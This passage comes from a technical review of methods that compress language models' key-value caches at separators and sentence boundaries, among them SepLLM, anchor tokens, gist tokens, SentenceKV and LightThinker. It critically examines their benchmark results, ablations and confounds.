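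GSM8K has the same limitation. StreamingLLM's 383 entries make up 47.54% of the cache, so the average text is about 800 tokens long. Most of that is the eight worked examples. The new problem is usually a few sentences long and, together with the model's solution, should mostly fit among the 256 neighbours. The model therefore rarely has to recover details of the new problem from separators, and the benchmark mainly tests whether separators can stand in for the worked examples.

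This makes the result similar to that of Bai and colleagues, who found that models could solve a new case well when they could read only the template or the stopwords of earlier examples. As in their experiments, part of the benefit may come from information about the format of a solution. Running the benchmark without worked examples would show how many points the model gains from them.

### Separators as a share of the cache

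In the main results, SepLLM keeps 47.36% of the full cache on GSM8K, and StreamingLLM with the same window keeps 26.00%. By these figures, the separators outside the window account for the difference of about 21 points. An appendix gives 31.92% for StreamingLLM, which would leave only about 15 points for the separators. The appendix is probably right, because 259 entries out of about 800 tokens is 32%. On either figure, the recent tokens take up more of SepLLM's cache than the separators do.

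The same appendix compares different choices of separators, always with 256 neighbours:

| Kinds of separator | GSM8K accuracy | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 77.18 | 47.36% |
| Four | 76.68 | 37.92% |
| Two | 70.66 | 36.44% |
| None | 68.84 | 31.92% |

Four common kinds of separator provide nearly all of the benefit. They increase the cache by only 6 percentage points, or about 50 entries, and raise accuracy by almost 8 points. The other five kinds increase the cache by more than 9 points and raise accuracy by half a point, which is within the sampling error.

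Many of those extra entries may not close a segment. The nine kinds of separator, all listed in the December 2024 version, include the space. In ordinary English text, Llama 3's tokenizer attaches a space to the word that follows, but it makes the space before a number in digits a separate token. SepLLM therefore treats the space before "48" in "sold clips to 48 of her friends" as a separator. That space is in the middle of a clause, and causal masking prevents it from storing information about the number after it. Mathematics problems contain many such spaces, so the default setting probably understates how far separators alone could compress the text.

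Keeping four kinds of separator instead of two raises accuracy by 6 points and adds only about a dozen entries. Some kinds must matter much more than others. Removing one kind at a time would show which ones matter most, and whether a few positions in the worked examples account for most of the benefit.

### Keeping other tokens instead

Any token spread through the examples might help as much as a separator. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a variant called FixLLM, which keeps one token at fixed intervals in place of the separators:

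| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K cache | MMLU accuracy | MMLU cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepLLM | 77.18 | 47.36% | 64.68 | 44.61% |
| FixLLM, every fourth token | 72.71 | 49.08% | 62.91 | 53.32% |
| FixLLM, every fifth token | 70.43 | 45.64% | 62.33 | 50.20% |

On GSM8K, SepLLM's cache size is halfway between those of the two variants, and its accuracy is 5.6 points higher than their average. On MMLU, FixLLM does slightly worse than StreamingLLM with comparable memory, so keeping evenly spaced tokens helped less than widening the window.

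The ablation studies on Pythia and RuleTaker lacked a control like FixLLM. It shows that separators are more useful to this model than evenly spaced tokens, and that neither the number of entries nor their spread through the text can explain the advantage.

Separators may work better than tokens kept at a fixed interval for reasons other than holding summaries. A fixed interval often selects a fragment of a name or a word in mid-phrase, and the model may rarely have attended to such tokens over long distances during training. Separators are common tokens that later heads may have learned to find. They also received a lot of attention in the original attention maps, so some of them may be useful as attention sinks.

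Keeping the last word of each segment, or an equal number of frequent words such as "the", would be a stronger baseline than FixLLM. Three methods that select tokens by the attention they receive scored between 75.8 and 76.5 on GSM8K with about as much memory as SepLLM. These scores are within the sampling error of SepLLM's 77.18, so punctuation isn't the only good criterion. It would help to know how many of the tokens those methods select are separators.

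Swapping value vectors, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas and periods, would test more directly whether separators store summaries. Each vector could be replaced with one from the same kind of separator in an unrelated prompt. If accuracy then fell from 77% towards StreamingLLM's 69%, that would suggest the model needs what each separator stores about the text around it.

### Relays through the neighbouring tokens

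SepLLM's mask also allows information about distant words to reach later tokens without passing through separators. Suppose a word is 400 tokens before the end of the prompt. A token 200 positions later can attend to it in one layer, and the final token can attend to that token in the next. With 256 neighbours, each layer extends the reach by 255 positions, so information can cross an 800-token prompt in four of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers.

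Ordinary words can pass the information on, which may be part of why StreamingLLM scores almost 70% on GSM8K without keeping any separators from the middle. The separators then contribute the 7 or 8 points between StreamingLLM and SepLLM with the same window, not SepLLM's whole score of 77%.

Chen and colleagues also rely on such relays in a mathematical proof that a network with SepLLM's mask can approximate any continuous function from input sequences to output sequences as closely as desired. In the proof, neighbouring tokens carry information to and from the separators over several layers. The theorem concerns networks that can attend in both directions, as BERT does, and it proves that suitable parameters exist. It does not establish whether ordinary training finds them or whether Llama's periods hold summaries.

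The retrieval test has a more serious problem. Researchers hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask the model about it. StreamingLLM failed this test, while SepLLM found the needle in most cases. Since SepLLM discards the entries of the needle's words, Chen and colleagues conclude that the separators must hold the information.

But the versions of SepLLM in this test keep full attention in some layers:

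| Model | Neighbours | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 64 | First and last |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2,048 | First two and last two |

These layers need the entries of all earlier tokens, including the needle's. The memory figures for Pythia-160M confirm that the entries stay. With the mask in all twelve layers, the model keeps 25.40% of the cache. If two layers keep everything, the expected share is

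$$\frac{10 \times 25.40\% + 2 \times 100\%}{12} \approx 37.8\%$$

and Chen and colleagues report 37.75%. In the last layer, the final token can therefore read the needle directly from its words. Giving StreamingLLM the same full-attention layers would make the comparison fair, and using the mask in every layer would make it a test of the separators.

### Training a model to store summaries

The experiments so far applied the mask to a model already trained with full attention. Chen and colleagues also trained models with the mask from the start. They used Pythia-160M, the smallest model in the study, and about 300 billion tokens of text.

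LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage and is designed so that the final sentence alone isn't enough to guess it. SciQ consists of science questions. The results, with accuracy in percent, were:

| Attention during training | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | SciQ accuracy | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 34.83 | 33.28 | 81.50 | 100% |
| StreamingLLM, 64 neighbours | 44.03 | 26.74 | 75.80 | 15.28% |
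| SepLLM, 64 neighbours | 40.08 | 28.97 | 80.10 | 25.40% |
| SepLLM, 64 neighbours, first and last layers full | 33.41 | 32.80 | 81.20 | 37.75% |
| SepLLM, 128 neighbours | 30.16 | 33.18 | 82.60 | 32.27% |

Access to separators improves results on both tasks, but this time there is no StreamingLLM model with an equally large cache to compare against. On LAMBADA, going from 64 to 128 neighbours raises accuracy by 4.2 points and cache size by 7 points, while adding separators raises accuracy by 2.2 points and cache size by 10. On SciQ, however, the separators help more than the extra neighbours. The methods score nearly the same on four other benchmarks, and on two of those even the model with full attention does no better than guessing.

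With 64 neighbours, training with the SepLLM mask needs about 72% of the computation of full attention, and each step is about 1.5 times faster. According to a reply on the Hugging Face page for *SepLLM*, apparently from one of the researchers, full attention still gives lower perplexity after the same number of steps, but SepLLM does better when both models have had the same computation or training time.

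Chen and colleagues say that the mask forces the model to condense each segment into its separator. Information from outside the window can reach a token only through a separator, a chain of neighbours or the initial tokens, so training rewards the model for putting useful information on separators. Because the mask produces these summaries, they are not evidence about models with full attention.

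The same applies to models that meet the mask late in training. Chen and colleagues took Pythia-1.4B after 93,000 of its 143,000 steps and continued with the mask. The prediction loss fell as the model adapted, faster with a higher learning rate, but they don't report benchmark scores. They also fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B on long instructions:

| Model | Full attention, no fine-tuning | SepLLM after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning steps |
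|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.44 | 55.95 | 500 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.26 | 77.63 | 200 |

These are GSM8K scores, and SepLLM again uses 47.36% of the cache. Both models score slightly higher than the originals, but the originals had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the originals for the same number of steps with full attention would show whether the mask still lowers the score.

The small number of fine-tuning steps is weak evidence that the models already had summaries on their separators. SepLLM scored 77.18 on the instruct version without fine-tuning, so there was little left to gain. Chen and colleagues don't report a score for the base version before fine-tuning, so the size of its improvement is unknown.

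Developers have continued to build punctuation into training. *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses punctuation marks as boundary anchors when a model selects which blocks of text to attend to. Chen and colleagues tested FixLLM only on a model that had learned with full attention. Researchers could train a model with FixLLM's mask to find out whether punctuation has an advantage once the model can adapt. If a model trained to use every eighth token reached the same loss as one trained to use separators, a model could learn to store a summary on almost any regularly available token.

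## Other compression methods built on sentence boundaries

SepLLM can run on a model that was never trained with it, so any summaries it uses there must be ones the model already forms. Most other methods that compress text at sentence boundaries train the model to form summaries. Their results show what a token can be trained to hold, which may be much more than an ordinary period holds. A few methods use no summaries and rely on punctuation only to find where sentences end.

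### A mask that squeezes each sentence into one token

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor-based Large Language Models*, train a model to compress each sentence into its last token, which they call the anchor. They took the idea from the work on label words, but wanted a method for text that has no labels. Their mask allows attention from position $i$ to position $j$ where $M_{ij} = 1$:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and both are in the same sentence} \\ 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is an earlier sentence's anchor and } i \text{ is not an anchor} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

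In the soup example, the period can attend to the nine tokens before it, but "Overall" can attend only to the period and itself. Once the model has processed the period, the software deletes the entries for those nine tokens from the KV cache. An anchor can't attend to earlier anchors, so it has to summarise its own sentence.

One variant uses the periods already in the text as anchors. The other adds a new token after each sentence during training, and users can later place this token wherever they like, for example after each worked example in a prompt. Pang and colleagues continued the training of Llama-2-7B on about a billion tokens for each variant, then tested both on eight question-answering benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

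| Model | No examples | Five examples, full attention | Five examples, compressed | Entries kept for the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8 | 69.1 | 52.1 | |
| Trained with periods as anchors | 64.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 32 of 334 |
| Trained with added anchors | 65.1 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 5 of 334 |

Without training, the mask lowers performance so much that the model would do better with no examples. This doesn't prove that Llama 2's periods store no context, because the mask also hides the start token, one of this model's main attention sinks, from later sentences.

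With training, the compressed scores are close to the full ones, but the examples add only three or four points even without compression. Added anchors preserve 2.4 of the 3.4 points (71%), while periods preserve 1.0 of 3.2 (31%). The loss is also larger in perplexity on mathematical texts of 4,096 tokens, which rises from 3.07 to 4.40 with added anchors and from 3.04 to 4.14 with periods, so periods do better on this measure.

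When Pang and colleagues instead added an anchor after every ten tokens, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.6%, although the model kept more entries. They conclude that anchors belong at meaningful boundaries. But the model was trained only with anchors at the ends of sentences, so anchors in mid-phrase were outside its training data. Training another model with an anchor every ten tokens would allow a fairer comparison.

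### Gist tokens for a whole prompt

Gist tokens are trained summaries that don't depend on punctuation. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) insert one or more new tokens between an instruction, such as "Translate this to French", and the text it applies to. Later tokens can attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction, so the model has to learn to store the instruction in the gist tokens. Mu, Li and Goodman fine-tuned LLaMA-7B this way on 130,321 examples.

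The human-written instructions averaged about 26 tokens, and each instruction was replaced by a single gist token, hence the reported compression of "up to 26x". When ChatGPT compared the gist model's answers with those of a model that could read the full instruction, the gist model won 45.8% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. A model given one keyword from the instruction won 24.6%, and a model given none of it won 22.2%, which suggests that one token can learn to hold much more of an instruction than its topic.

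Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, found that gisting caused large performance losses on long contexts even with minimal compression, and that a simple baseline that averages activations did consistently better. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) tried to reconstruct the original context from gist tokens and traced the bottleneck to the information those tokens hold. So forcing information through a token doesn't guarantee that the model learns to store it well.

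### Several gist tokens after each sentence

*Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025) combines the two ideas by inserting one to eight gist tokens after every period, exclamation mark or question mark. Ordinary tokens can attend to their own sentence and to all earlier gist tokens. Unlike Pang's anchors, the gist tokens can also attend to earlier gist tokens, so a summary can build on previous ones.

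Tarasov and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with this mask on about 4 billion tokens. These are some of its final scores on long texts:

| Gist tokens per sentence | Compression on the recall task | Recall | Questions about long documents | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100 | 37.3 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 17.8 times | 3 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 8.9 times | 46 | 34.5 | 71.2 |
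| 4 | 4.4 times | 96 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| 8 | 2.2 times | 98 | 33.5 | 64.6 |

On the recall task, where the model must retrieve a specific item from the text, one token per sentence is almost useless and four are nearly enough. Scores on questions about long documents hardly change with the number of tokens. One token may be enough to store a sentence's general content, or the model may be able to answer many of these questions without the document. Asking the same questions with the document removed would distinguish these explanations.

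In the first stage of training, Tarasov and colleagues froze the model and trained only the embeddings of the new tokens. Recall was 0% even with eight tokens per sentence, and it rose to 95% once they trained the whole model. The first stage was short, at 0.1 billion tokens, but the result suggests that the original model couldn't already store exact details in a token after a sentence and retrieve them.

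They also tested SepLLM's released code on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without training, and recall fell from 100% to 10%. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two methods, but it reinforces the doubt about SepLLM's success at finding a hidden sentence.

### Retrieving whole sentences from the cache

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SentenceKV*, need no training and no summaries on separators. Their software splits the prompt at punctuation, then scores each token by the attention it receives from the last 32 tokens of the prompt. If the fast memory has room for 1,024 entries, the software keeps the 2,048 or 3,072 highest-scoring tokens in slower memory and discards the rest. Within each attention head, it then averages the keys of each sentence's surviving tokens. If $n$ tokens survive, with keys $k_1$ to $k_n$, the software stores

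$$\frac{k_1 + k_2 + \cdots + k_n}{n}$$

While the model generates a sentence, the software averages the sentence's queries so far and compares the result with the stored key averages. It then loads the original keys and values of the best-matching sentences until the fast memory is full. The averages serve only to find relevant sentences, and the model still attends to the original tokens in them.

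On 13 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SentenceKV averages 38.1, compared with 38.0 for the full cache and 37.4 for SnapKV, which selects tokens by attention alone. The gap between SentenceKV and SnapKV is wider when the model has to find one sentence hidden in up to 8,000 tokens. With 128 entries in fast memory, the model finds it 97.5% of the time using SentenceKV and 78.2% using SnapKV. The two methods have the same budget in fast memory, but SentenceKV has two or three times as many entries to choose from, which could explain much of its lead.

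To test whether sentences matter, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with chunks of equal size. Scores fell on all four tasks they report. But for two of the tasks, the scores listed for SentenceKV in this test are identical to the full cache's scores in the main results. If SentenceKV's own scores from the main results are used instead, its advantage over equal-sized chunks is 2.5 points on questions about stories and only 0.2 on questions that combine several documents.

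*SemantiCache* (2026) keeps the delimiters' own entries and merges similar entries within each chunk. *DynSplit-KV* (2026) scores each candidate delimiter using attention patterns instead of relying on a fixed list.

### Compressing reasoning after each step

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and the cache grows with every step. *LightThinker* (2025) trains a model to compress each step as soon as a blank line marks its end. The model then processes a few special cache tokens, which can attend to the question, the earlier compressed steps and the step just written. The software deletes the step's own entries from the cache, and the model continues from the question and the cache tokens.

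The researchers tested this on two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with nine cache tokens per step for Qwen and seven for Llama. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and the average peak number of tokens in the context:

| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen peak | Llama accuracy | Llama peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 62.90 | 4,336 | 71.25 | 3,571 |
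| LightThinker, at blank lines | 62.80 | 1,289 | 66.85 | 1,055 |
| LightThinker, every six tokens | 58.89 | 1,838 | 63.13 | 1,826 |
| Anchor tokens | 51.92 | 1,592 | 59.04 | 659 |
| H2O | 61.12 | 972 | 66.79 | 984 |
| SepLLM | 12.32 | 1,024 | 17.11 | 1,024 |

When LightThinker compresses at blank lines, Qwen's score barely drops and Llama's drops by 4.4 points. A version that compresses every six tokens scores almost four points lower than the blank-line version. Each version had its own training data, so unlike Pang's test of anchor positions, this comparison doesn't use positions unfamiliar to the model. The six-token segments are much shorter, so part of the difference may come from their length. Testing fixed-length segments as long as the average step would isolate the effect of the boundary.

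The number of cache tokens matters here too. With only one per step, Qwen's accuracy was 55.67%, about seven points lower than with nine.

*HybridThinker* (2026) also adds memory tokens after each step, but keeps the original step for a few more steps before deleting it. *MEMENTO* (2026) uses written summaries instead. Its prompt specifies that they should be about 10% of the original length and include equations and intermediate results. A person can check whether a written summary omits a number, which is much harder with the vectors of cache tokens.

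### Separators against attention scores

The last two rows of the table compare SepLLM, which uses separators to decide what to keep, with H2O, which keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. On Qwen, with a similar limit on the cache, H2O scores 61.12% and SepLLM scores 12.32%. According to *LightThinker*, models using SepLLM gradually lost their ability to write coherent text and often failed to stop generating.

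But this is a poor test of separators. Of SepLLM's 1,024 entries, only 64 could be separators from text outside the recent window, while 384 went to the first tokens of the text. H2O could use half of its entries for tokens with high attention scores. In SepLLM's own test on GSM8K, which kept every separator, the two kinds of method scored similarly. A better comparison would give both methods the same recent window and the same number of other entries, which SepLLM would fill with separators and H2O with high-attention tokens.

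It should also include a random choice. *Random Attention* (2026) keeps the prompt and discards other entries at random within each head. Across four models and six tasks, this matched the strongest methods for reasoning. One possible reason is that different heads lose different tokens. If eight heads each keep a random fifth of the tokens, the chance that at least one head keeps a given token is

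$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$$

SepLLM discards the same tokens in every head, so no head can read them later. According to *Random Attention*, the case where careful selection could still help is a fact stated only once. Such facts are rare in reasoning, which tends to repeat what matters, so recall tasks are better than reasoning tasks for testing whether a method has preserved a particular sentence.

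### Exact details

Compression often preserves a text's general meaning but loses its wording. In one of Mu's tests, the instruction listed "Arts & Culture" among the categories for a news title, but the gist version of FLAN-T5-XXL, another model in the study, output "Culture". Mu and colleagues note that the method is weak at copying phrases word for word.

Similar errors occur with numbers. In a GSM8K problem about a chocolate factory, a model using LightThinker worked out the right answer but then gave a wrong one. It needed to preserve 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000 at one compression step, and the researchers conclude that it lost the 8,000. They report that such errors are frequent. *SkipKV* (2025) found that discarding single tokens as redundant also removes numbers from important calculations, so the problem isn't specific to compression at boundaries.

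Translation depends on the details of every source sentence. Pang's model with added anchors scored 82.4 on German-to-English translation with full attention and 78.0 when it could attend to earlier sentences only through their anchors. Keeping the source text uncompressed raised the score to 80.0, so nearly half of the loss came from compressing the source.

### Text without convenient boundaries

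The methods differ in how they handle a long stretch of text without separators. Pang's period variant deletes nothing until it reaches a period. On one benchmark, it kept all 89 tokens of the worked examples and so saved no memory, evidently because the examples contained no periods it could use as anchors. SepLLM's recent window keeps moving, so a long passage can drop out of it with none of its entries kept. Tarasov's method can compress the whole passage only into the fixed number of gist tokens at its end.

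The evidence on whether longer segments lose more is mixed. Pang and colleagues say their largest loss is on BoolQ, the benchmark with the longest examples, but their results show larger losses for both variants on benchmarks with shorter examples, such as HellaSwag. An experiment that varies only segment length would be more informative.

Code has line breaks instead of sentence endings, and these capture only part of its structure. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) found that 78.2% of the tokens on which attention concentrates in CodeLlama-7B were line breaks. Keeping only the line breaks would discard the other 21.8%, so the paper's method trains added anchors for each line.

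Splitting text at punctuation can also put boundaries in the wrong place. In one test by Tarasov and colleagues, each example was a question ending in a question mark, followed by a label such as "label: 4" with no punctuation after it. The gist tokens came after the question mark, so the model compressed each label together with the next question. Adding a period after every label nearly doubled the score. In one of Pang's German texts, the sentence splitter put an anchor in the middle of a sentence, after "z.B.", the abbreviation for "for example".

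Languages with different punctuation are another problem. Tarasov's rule looks for three marks and would miss the Chinese full stop, which is a different character. Thai usually has no mark at the end of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SentenceKV may find the wrong boundaries in text without clear punctuation, and they suggest using a dedicated sentence splitter. That would work for SentenceKV, which needs only the boundaries, and for methods that insert their own tokens. It wouldn't help a method that keeps the cache entries of existing separators, because the end of a Thai sentence usually has no mark whose entry could be kept.
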